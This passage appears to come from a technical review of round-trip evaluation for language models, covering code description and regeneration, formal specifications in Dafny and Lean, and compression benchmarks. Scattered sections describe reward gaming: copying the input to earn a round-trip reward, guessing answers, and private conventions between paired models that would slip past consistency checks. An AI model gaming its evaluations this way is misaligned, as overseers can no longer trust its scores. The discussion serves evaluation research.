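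The shopping pages are a fairer test, because their HTML doesn't depend on the model's reading of the screenshot. Before training, the smaller model was right 69.0% of the time from the HTML and 62.9% from the screenshot. If its successes in the two forms were independent, it would be right in both 43.4% of the time and wrong in both 11.5% of the time. The answers could then agree at most 54.9% of the time, even if every pair of wrong answers matched. They actually agreed 63.9% of the time. Part of the difference arises because some questions are easier than others in any form, but the model's answers from the screenshot and the HTML clearly aren't independent.

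Switching form also doesn't prevent guessing. One ScienceQA picture shows two gas samples, labelled with the mass and speed of their particles. Given this picture and the answer "B", the model generated a question about which sample had a higher concentration of "compound X" after 24 hours of incubation. The picture doesn't answer that question, but a reader choosing at random between the two samples would still return "B" half the time and earn the reward.

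## Describing code in words and writing it again

When the input is a program, a computer can run the original and the rebuilt version and compare what they do. This suits code better than counting shared words, because two programs can look different and still behave identically.

Allamanis and colleagues built a test on this idea and called it round-trip correctness. It has four steps:

1. A model reads part of a source file with one region marked, and describes that region in plain English.
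2. The region is replaced by a comment that reads "TODO", followed by the description.
3. The same model writes new code to carry out the comment.
4. The project's unit tests run on the new version. The round trip scores 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

In one example, the marked region is part of a library function that returns only items that haven't appeared recently. The region updates a count when the function's memory is full. Gemini Pro's first description didn't mention that the memory must be full, and the resulting code failed. The second description included this condition, and the code passed. The third described an operation that wasn't in the original code, and the resulting code failed, so the region scored 1/3.

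In general, with N_f descriptions of each region and N_b rewritings of each description, the estimate is

score ≈ (1 / (N_f × N_b)) × Σ Σ sim(original, rewritten)

where the sums run over every description and every rewriting. Allamanis and colleagues used three descriptions and one rewriting of each. They made the descriptions fairly random, so that the three would differ, and kept the rewritings close to the model's most probable answer.

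They also limited each description to 128 characters, or roughly 20 words. This forces the model to summarize what the code does, stops wordy models from gaining an advantage, and makes copying harder, though not impossible.

### Forward lift

A model can often guess missing code from the lines around it. For the no-message baseline, Allamanis and colleagues replaced the description with "TODO: Implement." They call the gain over this baseline the forward lift:

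forward lift = round-trip score − no-message baseline

The table gives their results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The ordinary score is the share of problems a model solves from the human-written description. The baselines are calculated from the other two columns by subtraction.

| Model | Ordinary score | Round-trip score | No-message baseline | Forward lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
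| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.3% | 8.5% | −0.2 |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 29.3% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 3.3 |
| PaLM 2-S* | 37.6% | 18.3% | 8.5% | 9.8 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4% | 18.9% | 15.2% | 3.7 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3% | 31.7% | 11.0% | 20.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 15.2% | 19.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 9.8% | 30.4 |

DeepSeekCoder's descriptions helped a great deal in rewriting the code, while PaLM 2-S did just as well without its descriptions. PaLM 2-S* and Gemini Nano 2 had nearly the same round-trip score, but Nano would probably have achieved most of its successes without a description.

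Suppose a newer model rewrites a function called "is_palindrome" correctly 95% of the time, with or without its description. The score is high, but the lift from the description is zero. The function's name already gives the answer, so the description might be excellent, empty or wrong. The lift could not have exceeded 5 points, so a low lift may mean only that the code was easy to guess. As models get better at guessing, researchers need harder code to test the descriptions.

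### Agreement with ordinary benchmarks

Across the seven models, round-trip scores correlated with ordinary scores at 0.96 on both HumanEval and ARCADE, a set of data science problems. The rank correlations were lower, at 0.90 on HumanEval and 0.81 on ARCADE. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because the three PaLM 2 models are the same size and ranked in the same order on both kinds of score.

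But seven models whose scores range from 19.5% to 75.6% would probably rank in a similar order on most tests of coding. And the ordinary score measures only how well a model writes code from a description. The correlation is therefore good evidence that the round trip measures coding ability, but weaker evidence that it measures how well a model describes code.

The method's main advantage is that it works on code that has no human-written descriptions. Allamanis and colleagues applied it to 5,961 regions from 58 open-source Python projects. Scores varied widely between projects, with the highest for a collection of textbook algorithms and the lowest for jedi, a tool that analyses Python code. The average lift was 7.0 points for Gemini Nano 2 and 21.5 for Gemini Pro, slightly more than on HumanEval, where function names reveal much of what the code should do.

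They also tried the method on code edits. A model described the change between an old and a new version of some code, then used the description to try to make the same change to the old version. Gemini Pro exactly reproduced the new version 12.9% of the time, and Nano did so 5.2% of the time. Their word-overlap scores were much closer, at 73.7 and 72.3, because most edits change only a few words and even an untouched copy of the old code scores well.

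All these models are now obsolete, so their scores are of historical interest. The method is still in use, and its latest version replaces the unit tests with a more thorough check.

### Going round from a specification

Min, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Accuracy*, start from a human-written specification instead of existing code. In their method, IdentityChain, a model writes a program from the specification, describes that program in words, writes a second program from the description, and so on for up to five loops. They call a model self-consistent on a problem if every program in the chain gives the same test outputs as the one before it.

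The first program need not be correct. If the specification asks for a list in ascending order and the model sorts it in descending order, it can still describe its program accurately and write it again. Min and colleagues therefore also report a stricter measure, which requires the first program to be correct as well. The table shows results on a version of HumanEval with extra tests.

| Model | First program correct | Same outputs after one loop | Same outputs through five loops | Correct and the same through five loops |
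|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.8% | 84.0% | 76.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8% | 56.4% | 50.3% | 40.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 54.6% | 44.2% | 27.6% | 20.2% |

GPT-3.5 was almost as good as GPT-4 at writing the first program, but much worse at writing an equivalent program from its own description of the first. In one case it wrote a correct program and described it correctly, but the program it then wrote from the description behaved differently, an error that grading only the first two steps would have missed.

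Min and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 didn't understand what the programs and descriptions meant. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a failed loop, since the model may only have made a coding mistake when it wrote the code again. The faults they found in other descriptions are better evidence. One program checked that three inputs were all integers, but its description referred to them only as numbers. Two others returned −1 when they found no suitable value, which their descriptions left out. Some descriptions were correct in general but included examples with the wrong output.

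Min and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 could describe a program from its function name instead of its code. It had written an incorrect program under a meaningful function name, and when asked to describe the program, it described what the name suggested. Min and colleagues therefore renamed every function "func" after the first step. With the neutral name, GPT-3.5 described the faulty code correctly.

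Min and colleagues argue that self-consistency is distinct from ordinary accuracy, whereas Allamanis and colleagues stress how closely the round-trip score follows accuracy. The two views are compatible. The correlation between first-program accuracy and five-loop consistency, calculated from Min and colleagues' results for 13 model versions on this problem set, is about 0.92. Strong models generally do better on both measures, but two models with similar accuracy, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, can still differ a lot in consistency.

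### What passes when the tests are thin

Suppose an online shop's code gives free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more. A model describes this as "free shipping for orders over 50 euros", and the code rewritten from that description charges for shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros. If the tests cover only orders of 20 and 80 euros, the round trip succeeds and the error in the description goes unnoticed.

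If an error changes the output for a fraction p of inputs, then n tests on random inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an error affects 1% of inputs, 3 random tests will miss it 97% of the time, 16 will miss it 85% of the time, and 1,000 will almost never miss it. Programmers don't choose tests at random, and a good programmer would test an order of exactly 50 euros. But Min and colleagues' second problem set, MBPP, has only about 3 tests per problem, compared with 16.5 in the extended HumanEval. GPT-3.5 returned to the same outputs after one loop on 86.4% of MBPP problems and 56.4% of HumanEval problems. Some of that gap may come from errors that three tests didn't catch, though the problems also differ.

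Allamanis and colleagues found the same weakness when they chose regions of code from real projects. The tests ran every region they considered, but deleting the region did not change the results about 40% of the time. For those regions, a blank description and a blank rewriting would have passed. They discarded them, but a region could remain if a single test depended on it, and that test might check only part of what the region does.

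Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, measured how many errors a much larger set of tests would miss in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Their tests compared circuits on tens of thousands of random inputs. When a language model planted subtle errors in circuits that have memory, these tests caught 65% of them, while tests written by a language model caught 40%. Even with the better tests, about a third of the faulty circuits would have counted as successful returns. They also cite a false-positive rate of up to 60% for APPS, a set of programming problems that mostly have only one or two sets of tests.

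Tests can also be too strict. Min and colleagues compare error messages in full, so two programs that reject the same bad input with different messages count as different. Even so, of the measures they tried, matching test outputs agreed best with people's judgements of whether GPT-3.5's descriptions matched its programs. Those judgements correlated at 0.46 with matching test outputs, 0.29 with whether both programs passed or both failed, and 0.18 with CodeBLEU, a measure of overlap designed for code.

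More tests reduce the risk of missing a difference but can't eliminate it, so some researchers use formal proof, which the next section covers. Others avoid the problem by choosing tasks with one exact right answer, as *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) does.

### Scoring descriptions without unit tests

*SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026), the newest version of the method, uses the round trip to judge descriptions of code rather than the models that write the code, because AI agents increasingly work from such descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrites the code from every description. A program then generates test inputs, runs the original and rewritten code on them, and reports the share of inputs that produce identical outputs.

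To check these scores, the two researchers compared 100 pairs of descriptions of the same code and agreed on which was more correct in 84 of them. The round trip ranked 96% of those 84 pairs the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored each description after reading it and the code, matched the researchers on only 51% and 60%. The 16 excluded pairs were probably harder, but the gap is still large. Running the code revealed errors that much stronger models missed when reading it.

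Dristi and Dwyer give the backward step the function's name and the names of its inputs, and they don't subtract a no-message baseline. This matters little when they compare two descriptions of the same function, because the names help both equally, but it matters more for a model's average score. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.88 and the very small Phi-3.5 Mini averaged 0.82. Their scores may be close partly because many of the functions are easy to guess from the names alone.

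Gemini often earned its high score by going through the code step by step and reusing the code's own variable names. Such a description is accurate, but it tells a reader little that the code doesn't. Dristi and Dwyer therefore added a second measure, which they call abstraction. Three models each write three programs from the description, and the score is

abstraction = 1 − average similarity between pairs of the nine programs

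The abstraction score is low when the nine programs are much alike, as happens when the description specifies every step. A description of only what the code should achieve allows the programs to differ. A vague description does too, so a high abstraction score is only useful alongside correctness. Most modern models scored between 0.25 and 0.50 on abstraction. CodeT5, a small older model, scored higher on abstraction but lower on correctness.

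Which quality of a description matters depends on the task. When other models had to write a faster version of a function from its description, correctness correlated at 0.59 with whether the new version worked. This high correlation isn't surprising, because the task is very close to the backward step of a round trip. When models had to find the matching function in another programming language, only abstraction had a clear correlation, of 0.18. When they had to write tests, more abstract descriptions were associated with worse results.

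### Reciting the code

A step-by-step description is a mild form of the recitation that Allamanis and colleagues warned about, in which the backward model can get a perfect score just by copying the code. Forward lift wouldn't expose this, because recited code would help the backward model enough to make the lift as high as possible. The 128-character limit prevents long regions from being recited in full, but the regions from real projects were 32 to 384 characters long, so the shorter ones would still fit.

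The danger is greatest when developers train a model on the score. However, researchers who train models to describe code typically reward similarity to a human-written description instead, according to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026).

A safer option is to use the round trip to choose training data, so that no model is rewarded for passing it. Zhu and colleagues had one model describe about 150,000 pieces of Verilog and another write code from the descriptions. They removed examples that were too easy or whose rewritten code differed from the original, which left about 3,100 for the final stage of training.

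The filter also comes with a proof that if the code always comes back equivalent, the description must match the code. The proof assumes that any description a model is certain to give is correct. A model that always swapped "rising" and "falling" when describing a signal would break this assumption, but a partner that always swapped them back would still return the right circuit. The proof therefore excludes such private conventions by assumption. In practice, two separately trained models are unlikely to share one, which is a better reason to trust the filter.

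### Training on the score

In *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a round-trip score, but for chemistry rather than programming. The models write molecules as strings of letters and symbols. Their tasks include describing a molecule in English and working out which chemicals could react to make a given product (retrosynthesis).

They start with two copies of a model, train one as the forward step, and freeze the other as the backward step. The backward model doesn't have to write anything. The reward is how probable it considers the original input x, given the forward model's output y:

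reward = (1 / L) × log p(x | y) + α × F(y)

L is the length of x. F(y) is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the weight given to format. The first term is never above zero. If its lowest value in early training is −6, α is 6. A badly formatted output can then score at most 0, however easily the backward model recovers the input from it, while a correctly formatted one will normally score at least 0.

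The format term was essential for retrosynthesis. The product and the starting chemicals are written in the same notation, so the forward model could just repeat the product. To prevent this, a chemistry program checks that the output consists of several distinct, valid chemicals. The table shows how often the output exactly matched the known answer after training one of the models, ChemDFM.

| Task | With format term | Without |
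|---|---|---|
| Molecule from description | 55.3% | 55.0% |
| Product of a reaction | 60.1% | 59.7% |
| Retrosynthesis | 32.3% | 15.7% |

Before this training, the model scored 31.1% on retrosynthesis. Training with the format term therefore helped slightly, and training without it halved accuracy. Allamanis and colleagues predicted this behaviour.

Copying wasn't a problem when one side was English and the other was a molecule. Kong and colleagues suggest this is because the frozen backward model gives the right answer a low probability when its input is a molecule string instead of the expected description. This protection may be weaker for code, because programmers often quote code in ordinary comments, so code in a description wouldn't be unusual input for a model. A format check could reject a description that runs as a program, but a line-by-line paraphrase would pass. Kong and colleagues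 mention translating between programming languages as a possible next use but haven't tested it.

The training improved the English descriptions. ChemDFM could exactly recover 23.9% of molecules from its own descriptions, up from 17.0%. The descriptions also became more like those written by people, although the model saw no human descriptions during this training. Word overlap with the human descriptions rose from 0.29 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

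One molecule shows both the benefit and a remaining weakness. The original model wrote only "The molecule is a triglyceride", which fits many molecules. After one round of training, it correctly named the acid the molecule is built from, which the backward step needs. It also added that the molecule is a metabolite of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which the human description doesn't mention. After a second round, it said only that the molecule is a metabolite. The reward barely depends on whether such a claim is correct, because knowing where a molecule occurs hardly helps to draw it.

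## Checking code, description and formal specification against each other

Unit tests run a program on a few inputs, but a proof can cover every possible input. A proof requires a formal specification, which states in logic what the program must do. Software called a verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the specification. If it succeeds, the check of the code against the specification doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

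But the verifier never receives the user's request, so it can't detect a specification that requires the wrong thing. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specification for sorting a list that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. Someone still has to compare the specification with the request, and regenerating one form from another can help with this.

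### Clover's six checks

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) checks a program's code, docstring (a description in plain English) and formal annotations against each other. The annotations state which inputs the program accepts and what must be true of its output. The programs are in Dafny, a language with its own verifier, and GPT-4 regenerates one form from another. Each pair of forms is checked once in each direction.

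| Check | What GPT-4 writes | How the result is compared |
|---|---|---|
| Code to annotations | Nothing | The verifier proves that the code meets the annotations |
| Docstring to annotations | New annotations | The verifier proves that the old and new annotations are equivalent |
| Annotations to code | New code | Both programs run on five test inputs |
| Docstring to code | New code | Both programs run on five test inputs |
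| Annotations to docstring | A new docstring | A separate GPT-4 call compares the two docstrings |
| Code to docstring | A new docstring | A separate GPT-4 call compares the two docstrings |

A program has to pass all six checks. Each is only half a round trip, because the regenerated form can be compared with the original.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 60 textbook programs that they wrote and checked by hand. They also made four wrong versions of each, all of which passed the verifier. Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs (75%), or 52 (87%) when each check had ten attempts and one success was enough. It accepted none of the 240 wrong versions in either case. If those versions were independent, the true acceptance rate for wrong programs could still be as high as about 1.2%. The uncertainty is larger than that because each small program produced four of them.

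Clover also did well on 50 Dafny programs from another research group. Seventeen were out of scope, mostly because they needed helper functions. Of the other 33, Clover accepted 24, all of them correct. It rejected nine, six of which contained mistakes that the group had missed.

### A specification that is true but too weak

Sun and colleagues' running example is a program that finds the largest number in an array. Its docstring is "Returns the maximum value m present in the array a". In words, its annotations are:

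- The array is not empty.
- No element is greater than m.
- Some element equals m.

If someone leaves out the last line, the remaining annotations are still true of the code, so the verifier still passes it. But for the array 3, 7, 2, they now allow 7, 8 or 1,000 as the answer.

The check from docstring to annotations catches this. GPT-4 reads in the docstring that m is in the array and includes that condition in its new annotations. Dafny then can't prove the old and new annotations equivalent, because 1,000 satisfies only the old ones.

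The check from annotations to code may well fail to detect a missing annotation. GPT-4 receives the weakened annotations under the neutral name "foo", but it may guess that they describe a maximum and write the usual program, in which case the outputs match. The check from annotations to docstring isn't reliable here either, because GPT-4 often overlooked missing information when it compared two docstrings. The two checks between code and docstring don't use the annotations about the output, so they can't detect that one is missing.

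The results for all 60 programs with weakened annotations show the same pattern. The check from docstring to annotations rejected all 60, while the check from annotations to code rejected 26, or 16 with ten attempts.

The third form matters most when the other two are wrong in the same way. In another set of 60 wrong versions, Sun and colleagues weakened the docstring and the annotations together, so that these two still agreed. The code did more than the docstring said, and the check from code to docstring rejected 51 versions. The check from docstring to annotations rejected 44, although those two forms matched. Perhaps GPT-4 wrote the full specification when the weakened docstring stated only part of it, in which case this check was right to reject those versions but did not detect the actual error.

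Most of the correct programs that Clover rejected failed because GPT-4, which is now long out of date, wrote invalid Dafny. Newer models should do much better. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, the coding agent Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark that uses Lean, another formal language. Sun and colleagues also tried Clover on 41 correct programs in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, and it accepted 36. But the requirement that a docstring fix exactly one output for every input is hard to meet outside textbook exercises.

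### Turning formal mathematics back into English

Mathematicians use Lean to write theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement means the same as the textbook's. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 problems in a standard benchmark that were impossible to prove because of mistakes in translating them into Lean.

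A mistranslation can also make a theorem too easy to prove. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, discuss the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (such as a closed interval) attains its maximum, meaning that its value at some point x is at least as high as its value at every point y. If the formal version swaps the order of "some x" and "every y", it means only that for every y there is some x where the value is at least as high, which is trivially true because x can be y itself.

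To catch such errors, one model translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing the original English, and a judge compares the two English texts. Translating from Lean is easier for models than translating into it. *AIProver* (2026) explains that a formal statement is complete and unambiguous, whereas an English theorem often leaves assumptions unstated.

Amster and colleagues compared this method with a direct judge, which reads the requirement and the formal text together. Their test has 3,234 pairs in four formal languages. A third of them contain harmless rewrites, so a judge can't score well just by detecting edits. The table shows the results for Dafny and Lean when both methods had the same list of harmless rewrites and typical errors. The Lean acceptance rates are calculated from the published averages.

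| Method | Dafny, wrong ones caught | Dafny, correct ones accepted | Lean, wrong ones caught | Lean, correct ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 92.3% | 85.6% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Back-translation | 94.5% | 91.7% | 88.4% | 87.4% |

In Dafny, back-translation raised fewer false alarms than the direct judge and missed fewer errors. In Lean it raised far fewer false alarms but accepted 11.6% of the wrong statements, nearly three times as many as the direct judge. Amster and colleagues report an average of the two rates, which favours back-translation in all four languages, but someone using the check for oversight may care more about the errors it misses.

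The advantage also depends on the judge. When the judge saw both the back-translation and the formal text, weaker models gained up to 27 points over a plain direct judge. The strongest, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored within a point of its result from reading the two originals with the same list. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, on Lean statements written by a model, in which the direct judge did clearly better. A person who can't read Lean can still check a back-translation against the original, an advantage these scores don't measure.

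Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent translate a textbook into Lean. They then used both methods to check the result and two other groups' translations, all of which Lean had accepted. The direct judge found that 42% of the statements in the agent's translation differed from the book, and back-translation found 40%. For one of the other translations, the figures were 18% and 19%. One theorem in the book covers square matrices of any size, but the Lean version proves it only for sizes 1 to 7.

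The totals are close, but the two methods often flagged different statements. On the translation with the lower error rates, they agreed on 78.4% of statements, compared with about 70% if they had flagged 18% and 19% of statements at random. Two of the researchers regraded 20 of the direct judge's verdicts and agreed with 18, but this doesn't show which method was right when the methods disagreed.

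As translations improve, a larger share of rejections will be false alarms. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) required two direct judges from different model families to approve each Lean statement. A later review of the rejections for two of the systems they tested found that only 4 of 54 were real translation errors.

### Back-translations that repair the statement

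A back-translation is useful only if it describes the formal text as written, including its mistakes. Amster and colleagues tested the effect of also giving the back-translating model the original requirement. The share of wrong statements caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, while the share of correct ones accepted held steady or rose. When given the requirement, the model tended to describe what the author had meant.

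Comments and names in the formal text can give away the same information. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, therefore remove all comments before back-translation. But a model may still recognise a familiar theorem. *Herald* (2024) describes a correct Lean version of an exercise stating that if a product of spaces is regular (a property in topology), then so is each space. The back-translation stated the converse, that if each space is regular, then so is the product. The converse is the better-known theorem, so the model may have reproduced it instead of translating the Lean version. This caused a false alarm, but the same substitution could have hidden some other mistake if the Lean version had contained one.

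Translating a formal statement into ordinary English can hide an error even when the model translates every symbol. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists this among the causes of faulty formal statements. A model would probably translate the operation as "3 minus 5", which matches the original text, so the judge would find no mismatch.

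Readers make similar repairs. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), the researchers judged 76% of one model's translations from formal language into English to be more or less correct, compared with 25% in the other direction. But they assumed readers would correct mistakes when the intended meaning was obvious. A judge that makes the same allowance will miss many of the errors it is supposed to find.

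Mei and Douglas ran into a different problem with a theorem about Fresnel integrals. Its Lean version assumed two conditions that contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem was provable but vacuous. The judge still called the back-translation faithful, and they found the error only when they reviewed the proof. They now replace the conclusion with an arbitrary one and check whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof didn't depend on the conclusion. Where possible, they also compute both sides of an equation at sample points.

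Combining these checks with a direct judge and back-translation meant that 4.8% of the statements accepted in the paper's own test set were wrong, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.5 as a direct judge. But the combined method also flagged 45.1% of the correct statements, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.5.

Training on the back-translation score would reward repairs too. In *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, Shebzukhov (2026) trained a small model to write Lean, rewarding it for similarity between the original English and the back-translation. The average similarity reached 0.669, compared with 0.513 after ordinary training on examples. Because training rewarded this similarity, the rise doesn't show that the Lean statements became more faithful.

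### Comparing logic with logic

One way to avoid a lenient judge is to add another translation step and compare two formal versions. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) did this with rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translated each rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, then checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent.

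The check compares the two logical versions exactly, but it compares neither with the original rule. Suppose a rule forbids passing a stopped school bus unless its driver signals to go ahead, and the first translation into logic drops the exception. The English produced from that version won't mention the exception, and neither will the second logical version. The two logical versions are equivalent, so the faulty translation passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses omissions of this kind.

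A pass may still be some evidence that the first step was correct, because rules that are hard to translate once are probably hard to translate again. One of the researchers checked 25 rules without knowing the solver's verdict. Of the 14 that had passed, one had a minor error, and of the 11 that had failed, three did. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but most of its failures were false alarms.

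### When all three forms agree

Suppose a factory engineer asks for a program that finds the largest deviation from a target temperature. Three readings are −9, 2 and 4 degrees from the target, so she wants the answer 9. A model treats "largest" as the highest number and writes Clover's maximum program, with its docstring and full annotations. The program returns 4 but passes all six checks, because the code, docstring and annotations are consistent with each other even though all three are for the wrong task.

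Clover's record of accepting no wrong programs doesn't cover this case. Sun and colleagues left out versions in which all three forms had changed, partly because a consistent set of changes produces a correct version of another program. They acknowledge that Clover can't detect an edge case that all three forms miss. They hadn't seen this in their experiments and expect it to be rare, because language models learn from text written by people. But their docstrings were deliberately precise, unlike many ordinary requests.

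Mathematical sources can have the same flaw. *Formal Conjectures* includes a category for problems whose published wording clearly differs from what the author intended, such as one by Paul Erdős. A faithful Lean version reproduces the flaw, so its back-translation matches the source.

Only the person who made the request can correct a misreading that all three forms share. Some of the tools that Amster and colleagues describe therefore show users parts of the translation, or example behaviours that distinguish one reading from another. The engineer could say at once that deviations of −9, 2 and 4 should not give 4, but she could not have spotted the misreading from a test with only positive deviations.

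## Round trips with an exact right answer

Deciding whether a rebuilt sentence or picture is close enough to the original often takes judgement, but a short program can check compressed text, arithmetic and plain numbers. This removes most disputes about the similarity measure and makes other problems easier to find.

### Compressing a string by hand

Run-length encoding shortens a text by replacing each run of identical characters with the character and a count. To encode "aaabccaa", start at the left and count until the character changes:

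- Three a's give (a, 3).
- One b gives (b, 1).
- Two c's give (c, 2).
- Two more a's give (a, 2).

Decoding the list means writing each character the stated number of times. The last two a's need their own entry because adding them to the first three would give (a, 5), (b, 1), (c, 2), which decodes to "aaaaabcc".

*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* uses run-length encoding and three other methods to test whether language models can work through code without running it. Lempel-Ziv-Welch (LZW) replaces strings that have occurred before with numbers from a growing dictionary. Huffman coding gives common characters shorter strings of bits. Arithmetic coding turns the whole text into one number between 0 and 1.

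The benchmark, RoundTripCodeEval, has 250 inputs, including patterned strings, server logs, configuration files and small tables. For each input and method, a model has four tasks:

1. Encode the text, given the encoder's code.
2. Encode the text, given only the decoder's code.
3. Decode the result, given the decoder's code.
4. Decode the result, given only the encoder's code.

The second and fourth tasks require inversion, which means working out the reverse of the code supplied. An ordinary program can compute the right answer to all four tasks, so the researchers can mark each step separately, and a model can't pass by using a private code. For example, a model that wrote every count one too high and subtracted one when decoding would return every text perfectly but fail the encoding tasks.

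The main results cover open models with 1 to 33 billion parameters. The table shows how often the strongest of these, QwQ-32B, gave exactly the right answer.

| Method | Encode, given encoder | Encode, given decoder | Decode, given decoder | Decode, given encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 32.0% | 36.8% | 26.1% | 35.0% |
| LZW | 15.5% | 16.2% | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Arithmetic | 12.6% | 18.3% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
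| Huffman | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 4.7% |

### Succeeding each way and failing the round trip

The researchers conclude that models can do well in one direction and still fail to keep the two directions consistent. Their clearest examples come from QwQ-32B after they trained it on step-by-step records of the programs running. With five attempts per item, it decoded up to half of the Huffman items but still encoded none. With arithmetic coding the imbalance was reversed, and in one setting the model encoded 79% of the items and decoded 31%. These percentages look like fractions of small test sets, such as 4 out of 13, so they are rough. A round trip needs both steps, so it can't succeed more often than the weaker one.

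When a model has some success in both directions, the round trip can still fail most of the time without any special inconsistency. Before the extra training, QwQ-32B encoded 32.0% of the run-length inputs correctly when given the encoder, and decoded 26.1% when given the decoder. If successes in the two directions were independent, it would get both right for

0.320 × 0.261 ≈ 8.3%

of the inputs. The true figure could be anything from 0% to 26.1%, depending on how far the successes overlap. To show that the model lacked coherence between the two directions, the researchers would need to find that it got both right less often than its separate error rates predict. They report the four tasks separately, with no joint score, so their results don't settle this.

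### The argument for inversion

The researchers argue that inverting a function is stronger evidence of understanding than running it forwards. Models have seen many examples of programs and their outputs, so they may predict an output by matching familiar patterns. To invert a function, they must work out what it does and construct its reverse, which the researchers argue takes more than local pattern matching.

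The argument holds only if the model has to construct the inverse itself, and with these four methods it may not have to. All four are decades old, and textbooks give the encoder and decoder together. The printed prompt for run-length encoding describes the list as an "RLE-compressed string", and the inversion prompts state whether the supplied function encodes or decodes. A model that recognises the method can recall the usual decoder and ignore the supplied code.

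QwQ-32B's scores fit this explanation. In all seven pairs of tasks where it scored above zero, it did better when it had to invert the supplied code than when it only had to follow it. If it had been building each inverse from scratch, the extra work should have lowered its scores. Some of the weaker models did do worse at inversion. DeepSeek-Coder-33B encoded 7.2% of the run-length inputs when given the encoder and 0.2% when given the decoder. So inversion separates some models from others, but success at it may show only that a model knows the textbook method.

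The test would be fairer if the rule were changed slightly, for example by having the encoder add 1 to the count whenever the character is a vowel. "aaabccaa" then becomes (a, 4), (b, 1), (c, 2), (a, 3), and the textbook decoder returns "aaaabccaaa". Only a model that had used the supplied code would subtract the extra 1s. Success on many unfamiliar rules like this would support the researchers' argument much better than success on well-known ones.

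### Failures that need not be misunderstandings

A model can understand run-length encoding perfectly and still make a slip while writing out a long answer. If it gets each character right 99.5% of the time, it will reproduce 300 characters without a mistake only

0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

of the time. The benchmark's results contain several signs of such slips. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave the exact run-length encoding for 20% of the inputs, but its answers averaged 84 out of 100 on a measure of character-level similarity to the right ones. Of 19 models in a separate breakdown, 18 solved "QWERTYUIOP", which suggests that nearly all of them knew the rule. None solved the hardest inputs, mostly long strings of DNA letters.

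Even frontier models make such mistakes. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings of 0s and 1s, or to turn a list of measurements into a Python list. All failed on a substantial share of inputs, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer inputs.

Repetition made copying harder. When Wen and colleagues built 1,000-character strings by repeating a short block, accuracy was lowest for the strings with the fewest random changes to the pattern. They think models find their place by looking for text like what they have just written, and a repetitive string contains many matches. Two of the DNA strings that every model failed on in RoundTripCodeEval end in long repetitions, one of "AG" and one of "AAT".

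Some of the arithmetic coding tasks may have been impossible. Arithmetic coding starts with the interval from 0 to 1, narrows it with each character, and returns a number inside the final interval. The benchmark's encoder stores that number as an ordinary floating-point number, which has about 53 bits of precision. If a text uses 11 symbols equally often, each takes about 3.5 bits, so the number can identify a text of only about 15 characters. The configuration files that no model solved are several times longer, so rounding has probably destroyed much of the information needed to decode them.

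Encoding the same texts may have been scored too leniently. In an experiment where models revised their answers, the researchers counted a number as correct if it was within 0.001 of the right one. With 11 equally common symbols, the interval after three characters is 1/1,331 wide, so any number inside it would pass. If the main results use the same rule, a model could get credit for encoding a text when it handled only the first three characters correctly. This would help explain why QwQ-32B correctly encoded 12.6% of these inputs but decoded only 1.9%.

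Huffman coding has a different problem because a text can have several equally good codes. When two characters are equally common, either can come first, and the choice changes the bits. The benchmark accepts only the version that its own program produces. A model has the program's code and could in principle trace every tie, but a model that fails to do so may still understand Huffman coding. The printed prompts for decoding run-length codes also describe the required answer as a compressed list when it should be ordinary text, which may have lowered the decoding scores.

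These scores are also a poor guide to current models. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, but its main comparison uses models that are older and much smaller than the frontier models of that time. No results for frontier models on this benchmark seem to have appeared since. Frontier models would probably do far better, though the copying results suggest that they would still get some of the long inputs wrong.

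### Turning arithmetic into stories

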